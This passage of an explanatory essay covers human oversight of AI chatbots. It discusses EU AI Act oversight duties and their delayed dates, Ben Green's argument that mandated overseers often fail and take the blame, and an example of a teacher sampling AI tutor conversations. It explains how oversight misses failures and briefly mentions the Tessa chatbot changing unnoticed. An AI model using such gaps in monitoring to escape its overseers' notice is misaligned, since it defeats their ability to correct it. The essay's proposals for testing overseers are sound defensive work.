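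The help pages give no figures on how many families use these tools. Older data from social media suggest low uptake. Snap's chief executive told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 20 million American teens used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents may worry more about chatbots and sign up more often, but a control that needs the teen's consent is likely to miss many of the teens who most want to avoid it.

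### What European law asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

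Article 26 applies to the organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Together, the two articles cover observing, judging and stopping a system, but neither expressly entitles the overseer to rewrite the system's instructions or to find out whether a rewrite worked.

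These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, it moves the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Most of the personas described so far would fall outside both articles. Annex III lists particular uses within areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating in exams. A tutor that explains long division is probably not high-risk, but it may be if it assesses the student and uses the result to steer later lessons. The counselor's simulated patient would be outside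 the rules as a practice partner but could come under them if its scores counted toward a student's grade. A therapy chatbot may qualify as a medical device, depending on what its maker claims it can do.

The author's double, the newspaper's chatbot, a companion character and the Discord bot are unlikely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act in their ordinary roles. A volunteer who runs a bot purely as a hobby may not count as a deployer. Article 50 of the Act covers many more personas. Since August 2, 2026, it has required systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This protects readers who might mistake the author's double for the author, but it gives the author no say in what the double tells them.

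### When the overseer takes the blame

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that legally requiring an overseer can also make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, such as scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Research suggests that people are poor at overseeing such software. They often accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule the software, they frequently do so in the wrong cases.

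Green argues that such policies nevertheless reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software. When the software then does harm, the official who was supposed to catch the error tends to be blamed, although other people chose and built the software. He proposes that before adopting a system, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review both.

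Green was writing about government decisions. A chatbot's replies are harder to oversee in at least one respect, because there are so many of them and they reach the user immediately. Suppose a school assigns a teacher to oversee its AI tutor for one hour a week. At two minutes per conversation, she can read 30. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure, she has a 3% chance of seeing one each week, and it will take her about 33 weeks on average to find the first. Meanwhile, the school can assure parents that a qualified teacher oversees the tutor, and she is the overseer on record if a child comes to harm.

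The usual reply is that this is an argument against bad oversight, which better conditions would fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) says an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on her judgment, and suitable intentions. Article 26 similarly requires training, authority and support.

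The Therabot trial, in which clinicians read every message, suggests that oversight can work when an organization pays for it. In the incidents above, oversight failed when one condition was missing. OpenAI's testers had the skill and time to notice that something was wrong, but they couldn't delay the release. NEDA had the authority to take Tessa down but did not know for months that the chatbot had changed.

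Green's demand for evidence still applies, because a school can name a teacher in a policy and promise her "training, time and authority" without providing them. It could test the arrangement by adding 20 conversations with known failures to the teacher's reading over a term, without telling her which ones they are. If she finds 18, the school has some reason to rely on her reading, but if she finds six, it should give her more time or better tools, or stop telling parents that somebody is checking. The school should also test what happens after she reports a failure, by asking her to have the tutor switched off on a normal school day and timing how long it takes.
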